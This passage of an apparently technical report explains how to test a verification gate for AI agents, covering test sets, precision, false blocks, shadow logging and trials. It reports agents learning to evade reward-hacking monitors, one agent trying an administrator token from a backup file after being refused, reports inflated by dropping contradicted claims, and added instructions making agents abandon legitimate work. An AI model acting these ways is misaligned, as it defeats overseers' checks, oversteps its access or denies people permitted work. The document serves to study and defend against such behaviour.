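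The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside both groups, but one that screens job applicants would probably be covered from December 2027.

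## Testing the gate and finding its failures

Most of the tests described so far measured one part of a system, such as a detector or a reviewer. A company also needs to know how often the whole system stops a wrong payment and how often it delays a correct one. To find out, it can collect real runs, plant errors in some of them, label the results and test each stage separately. It can then let the gate record decisions without enforcing them, and then compare the agent with and without the gate.

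### Building the test set

The runs should come from the agent's real work, with the full tool log and the documents as they stood at the time. The company needs a random sample to measure false alarms, because a collection of interesting failures doesn't represent ordinary payments. It should also set aside whole tasks for the final test, so that nobody tunes and tests the rules on parts of the same run. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived behavioural rules from 461 recorded failures on 282 coding tasks, then tested the rules on 100 different tasks.

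Real contradictions are usually rare, so the company has to plant some. It can copy a run in which the ledger and the supplier's email agree, and change the email to say the order is cancelled. Each planted contradiction needs a harmless look-alike, such as an email cancelling a different order, or an invoice that differs from the ledger only by the tax. Without look-alikes, a detector that flagged every mention of a cancellation would get a perfect score.

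Harmless cases that resemble harmful ones often cause false alarms. In *ToolSafe* (2026), several guard models that caught most harmful tool calls also flagged many harmless ones, because hostile text elsewhere in the log was enough to trigger them. One gate in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting and 18 of 50 in its strictest. A classifier trained on the text of attacks, not on agents' actions, caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. Fifty actions are too few to show that false blocks are rare in the default setting.

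Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's gate for Claude Code missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of the real cases of overreach mentioned earlier. The two sets contain different kinds of action, which may explain much of the gap, but reporting planted and real cases separately is still safer.

Some of the planted errors should involve no contradiction. *ExComm* (2026) compared the beliefs of several agents working on the same problem and found that between 67.0% and 71.5% of errors conflicted with another agent's belief. For the rest, the other agents had either made the same mistake or formed no view. In the invoice case, a forged account number causes no contradiction if it appears in both the email and the supplier file. If the test set leaves such errors out, someone will eventually report the detector's score on contradictions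 as its score on all errors.

### Agreeing on the labels

Two people should label each case independently, using the record's states and without seeing the gate's decision. They need written rules first, because how they interpret a rule can change the result more than the gate does.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system that turns a written company policy into a gate that checks an agent's tool calls. Scoring the gate by its own rules would be circular, so they scored it with a separate, hand-written set. To check those rules, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 160 calls, and it agreed with the rules only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were factual errors by the judge and three were violations that the rules had missed. Another 43 depended on interpretation, mostly on whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes or only the next one.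 The agent without a gate broke the airline's policy in 66.3% of the changes it made if a "yes" covers only the next change, and in 36.8% if it can cover several.

### Testing each stage alone

Each stage should first receive correct input, prepared by hand, so that errors from an earlier stage don't obscure its own:

| Stage | Input | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The agent's text and tool results | Claims missed, claims whose meaning changed |
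| Detection | Claims extracted by hand | Contradictions found, look-alikes flagged |
| Decision | States assigned by hand | Outcomes that differ from the decision table |

Public collections such as ContraDoc can add cases for the detection stage, though they contain news and stories instead of ledgers. The decision stage is ordinary code with few inputs, so the company can test it almost exhaustively. If each of four claims can be supported, out of date, unknown, contradictory, refuted or unchecked, there are 1,296 combinations. Software can try them all and check that none with a contradictory claim releases a payment. The 24 cases from He and Yu were a small test of this kind.

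A system can miss many contradictions even when each stage scores well. Suppose extraction finds 90% of claims, and the detector finds 90% of the contradictions among the claims it receives. Extraction has to find both sides of a contradiction, so the two stages together catch about 73% of contradictions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if their errors are independent.

### Precision when contradictions are rare

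*Recall* is the share of contradictory outputs that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are contradictory. Precision depends heavily on how common contradictions are, even if the detector stays the same.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are contradictory. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of the 100 contradictory ones. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,900, it flags 495 of those. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, a precision of about 15%. The table shows the same detector in other settings:

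| Share of outputs that are contradictory | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 4,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 9 | 2% |

A detector that is wrong about most of its flags in daily use would therefore score 95% precision on a test set in which half the cases contain a planted contradiction. The company should measure recall on the planted cases and false alarms on the random sample, then combine them with the rate of contradictions it expects in daily use to calculate precision.

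Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than finding the last few contradictions. In the 1% case, perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. Reviewing the 585 flagged outputs at four minutes each would take 39 hours, including 33 hours on false alarms.

Most detectors give a score, so the company also has to choose how high a score should count as a flag. To compare the options, it can plot the error rate among released outputs against the share of outputs released. The next table shows four points on such a curve. The third row is the detector above, and the thresholds around it are invented:

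| Threshold | Contradictions caught | False alarms | Outputs released | Contradictory among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00% |
| Lenient | 60% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.40% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 94.2% | 0.11% |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.03% |

If a detector flagged outputs at random, about 1% of the outputs it released would still be contradictory, however few it released. The lenient setting removes 60 contradictory outputs and raises about 50 false alarms. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one removes only eight more contradictory outputs and adds nearly 1,500 false alarms. The strict setting might be reasonable for changes of bank account, but hardly for routine replies.

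The number of planted cases limits how precise these estimates can be. If a detector finds 45 of 50 planted contradictions, its true recall could plausibly be from 78% to 97%.

### False blocks over a long run

A small false-block rate adds up over many checks. The gate in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%, over 50 checks and 55% over 200. To keep the chance at 5% over 50 checks, the gate would need a false-block rate of about 0.1% per check.

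Anthropic can tolerate this rate because a false block usually leads to only one retry. A gate that ended the run at the first block would lose nearly one run in five.

The errors are probably not independent. If the gate misreads one supplier's invoices, the false blocks concentrate in that supplier's runs. Fewer runs are affected than if the errors were independent, but retrying doesn't help them. The company should count both false blocks and the runs that contain at least one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives formal definitions for single actions and for whole runs. For actions, it measures the chance that a gate alters an action that complied with the rules. For runs, it calls a gate *transparent* only if the gate never alters any action in a compliant run.

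### Recording decisions without enforcing them

Before the gate can block anything, it should run alongside the agent for a while and log what it would have done. The company's existing controls stay in place during this period.

Yu and colleagues did something similar with recorded runs. One policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. A language model turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time such a request makes sense. In the runs the agent had completed successfully without a gate, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a customer's phone line, so the researchers could see which use of the condition was wrong.

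Another rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the two lookup tools that identify customers. If the researchers had enforced it, no conversation could have got past the first step. They caught the problem with a simple check on the rules, but in a recording it would have appeared as a refusal at the start of every run.

Recordings are good for estimating false blocks and the reviewers' workload, but they can't show whether the agent would still finish its work if the gate blocked an action. A real block would have made the agent change its plan, whereas the recording continues with whatever the agent did without one. Measuring completed tasks therefore requires a gate that really blocks.

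### Comparing the agent with and without the gate

A fair comparison keeps the model, tasks and tools the same and repeats each task several times. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) comes close to this for coding agents, since most of its comparisons change only the approval step. Each approver judges the same kinds of command. When a command is blocked, the software undoes its effects and the agent receives the reason for the block.

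The comparison needs separate checks for whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused harm, because a gate can prevent all harm by blocking everything, or avoid lowering task completion by blocking nothing. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) hides both checks from the agent and runs them after it has finished. Its *safe success rate* is the share of tasks completed without the specified harm.

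Few trials from 2026 report both with and without a gate. The clearest results come from NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues tested on simulated customer service. AgentGuard is included for comparison, although it only adds instructions to the prompt and can't block anything:

| Trial | Violations, without | Violations, with | Tasks completed, without | Tasks completed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline, Gemma model | 66.3% of changes | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
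| NOMOS, airline, Llama model | 86.9% of changes | 7.1% | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| NOMOS, retail, Gemma model | 30.8% of changes | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| AgentGuard, coding, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% of runs | 26.7% | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The drop in violations is large in every row, but the gains in completed tasks are harder to interpret. With Gemma on the airline tasks, the gain on a single attempt could be due to chance, though the gated agent was significantly better at completing the same task two, three or four times in a row. With Llama, the gated agent passed 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of those passes involved no change. An agent whose gate blocked every change would probably have passed these runs too, and would have beaten the agent without a gate. Any such trial should include a block-everything gate as a baseline.

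Retail is a better test of whether the gate separates good changes from bad ones, because the agent made almost as many changes with the gate (582) as without it (611). Safe completions rose from 41.0% to 47.8% on the strict reading of customer confirmation, but only from 47.1% to 47.8% on the looser one.

The same system interfered with legitimate tasks where the agent has to act on something it has read. In one banking task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The gate allowed payments only to recipients that the user had named or paid before, so it refused the legitimate payment along with the fraudulent ones. In a set of office-messaging tasks, repairing one rule cut the attacks that got through from 15 in 105 to none, but also cut success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices takes nearly every account number from a document,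 so it would run into this problem constantly. Checking the number against a verified supplier file instead of the user's words would presumably fix this.

AgentGuard has a milder version of the same problem. With the added instructions, the agent abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without them. The 69% doesn't describe ordinary coding, because each task contained a planted trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the instructions. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), every defence tested made agents refuse more harmless requests.

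*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) isolates the effect of enforcing rules in code. When the researchers removed the enforcement code and left the agent's written rules in place, the agent completed as many tasks as before but broke the rules more often.

Two other trials had too few violations to measure the gate's effect. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 288 runs correctly and never proposed an unauthorised action, so the gate had nothing to stop. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents with neutral instructions and no gate took a forbidden action in 4 of 60 runs, and the planned analysis was inconclusive. If 1% of runs go wrong without a gate and 0.1% with one, a trial needs roughly 1,000 runs in each group to have a good chance of showing the difference. As models improve,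 researchers will increasingly have to introduce the problems themselves. They should then credit the gate only with what it stopped, as Yu and colleagues did by separately counting the attacks that the agent tried to carry out.

These trials tested rules about permissions, confirmations and recipients. None tested a gate that checks whether claims are contradictory or unknown. The customer-service gate of Uddin and colleagues comes closer because it checks calls against a record of observed facts, but it also has no state for a dispute between sources.

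A company also has to consider people who try to get around the gate. Anthropic's staff and outside testers attacked auto mode before the company made it the default.

### Benchmarks that follow evidence through a run

A completed task doesn't show how the agent treated the evidence along the way. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that examines this step by step for agents that search for answers. Experts annotated 190 runs with over 1,800 steps. At each turn, the evidence found so far gets one point if it is clear and one if it is sufficient, so that its state is 0, 1 or 2. Three measures build on this:

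- *Groundedness* is the share of reasoning steps that the retrieved evidence supports.
- *Recovery* is how quickly the agent gets from poor evidence to a state of 2. A run also counts as recovered if its answer is correct, so a lucky guess can count.
- *Calibration* is how closely the agent follows the policy of answering when the state is 2 and only then.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1-mini annotate 28,493 runs by versions of a small Qwen model. The plain model answered without reaching good evidence in 63.1% of runs. Versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did so in 35.3%, but they more often failed to answer despite good evidence (8.5% compared with 3.0%). Agents recovered fastest when they refined a search or followed it up, and hardly recovered at all when they repeated it. This is another reason for the gate to identify the problem when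 it sends a proposal back.

The trained agents answered correctly only 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without any supporting evidence. These models are small and old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the measures would work for any agent. SeekBench has no separate state for contradictory evidence. A team could add one by labelling each turn with the states of the record.

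*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests whether a model notices that something it remembers no longer holds. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Nothing in the second message contradicts the first. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, set within conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, and tests each in three ways. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. A misleading one requests a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third asks only for a commuting plan for the week.

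The best model in a group that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it. Newer models may well do better, but the third type of question is a useful addition to any test of a gate because it resembles agents' routine work. A payment agent faces it whenever someone says "pay this month's invoices" without mentioning that a supplier has changed banks.

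### Failures and how they show in the log

Most failures leave some trace in the log, provided that it records what the agent attempted as well as what it did:

| Failure | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| The software never extracted a claim | A long reply with few or no claims, or a later complaint about a statement that has no entry |
| A state is out of date | A "supported" claim whose evidence is older than another document about the same thing |
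| A summary dropped a claim's status | A disputed claim reappears in later notes without the dispute, and no entry resolves it |
| Endless revision | Several drafts for one goal, refused for the same reason |
| Vague answers | Fewer checkable claims per reply while complaints stay level |
| A state cleared without new evidence | A change from "contradictory" to "supported" with no new document or check in between |
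| A rule that blocks its own remedy | Nearly every call to one tool refused, across many runs |
| The agent declares itself finished too early | A "completed" message while required claims are still open |

Software can search for most of these failures every night. A claim that was never extracted from a reply is the hardest to find because the log has no record of it. Someone has to read a random sample of released replies and compare them with the extracted claims.

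Dropped statuses can make a report look better than it is. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) scores a report by the weighted share of its claims that have support. A report with seven supported claims, one unsupported and two contradicted scores 0.70 if all ten carry equal weight. That is below the 0.80 needed for release, so the system rewrites the report. If the rewrite leaves out the two contradicted claims, the score rises to 7/8, or 0.875, and the report is released even though the conflict remains. To keep scores from being inflated, *GSAR* counts contradicted claims in the denominator. Removing them from it in a test on 1,000 items raised the average score by 0.058 without changing the number of contradictions caught. But the formula can't count claims that are already missing from the text being scored. The gate should therefore compare each summary with the record and check what happened to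 every disputed claim.

To prevent endless revision, GSAR stops after a set number of attempts and marks the report as degraded, which is better than letting the last draft through as if it had passed. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the gate refused seven times to let one agent clear a calendar lock. The agent reported trying several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. No request reached the target service, so the attempt appears in the gate's log but not the service's, and a company that kept only the service's log would not have known about it.

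Signs of a premature finish matter most where software relies on the agent's own report. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared two ways of ending a run. When the model had to signal its own progress, 114 of 336 runs ended correctly, 62 broke off because the signal was missing, and 8 stopped too early. When the surrounding software decided instead, 164 ended correctly and neither failure occurred.

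### Using the gate's verdicts as a training reward

A company that trains its own agent may be tempted to reward it for passing the gate. The agent could then improve its score by being right more often, or by learning to make errors the gate doesn't detect.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model on three tasks with loopholes. One task rewarded biographies for the number of facts they contained, so the model could increase its reward by inventing some. A detector checked for such behaviour, and the model lost part of its reward with each detection.

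In the coding task, the one studied most closely, simple penalties of this kind mostly failed because the model learned to behave in ways the detectors missed. A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would hold up. Simulated detectors that made random errors did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate, since random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn. More careful designs reduced the unwanted behaviour in the other two tasks, including the biographies, and in some cases brought it back to its level before training. The results come from one small model that didn't reason before answering, so it's unclear how they carry over to large agents.

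An agent rewarded for passing a gate like this one could pass more easily by writing vaguely, so that extraction finds few claims. It could also avoid sources that might contradict its claims. If it never opens the supplier's email, the record contains no evidence against "order 17 is open", and the claim stays supported. A fixed list of required checks partly addresses this, because a check that the agent skips remains unknown.

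The SeekBench results show that training can have a narrow effect. The agents trained by reinforcement learning became more careful about when to answer, but their reasoning was less well grounded than that of the untrained model with a few examples in its prompt. Their training rewarded outcomes, not the gate's verdicts, so the results are only indirect evidence of what training on those verdicts would do.

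The safest course is to keep the gate's detectors out of training. A company that does use a detector as a reward should choose a different one from the gate's and have people regularly label a sample of the agent's outputs. If the training detector finds fewer and fewer problems while people keep finding them at the same rate, the agent is learning to evade the detector. Choosing between prompts or model versions by their pass rate also favors evasion, though less strongly, so that choice should also depend on the human labels.
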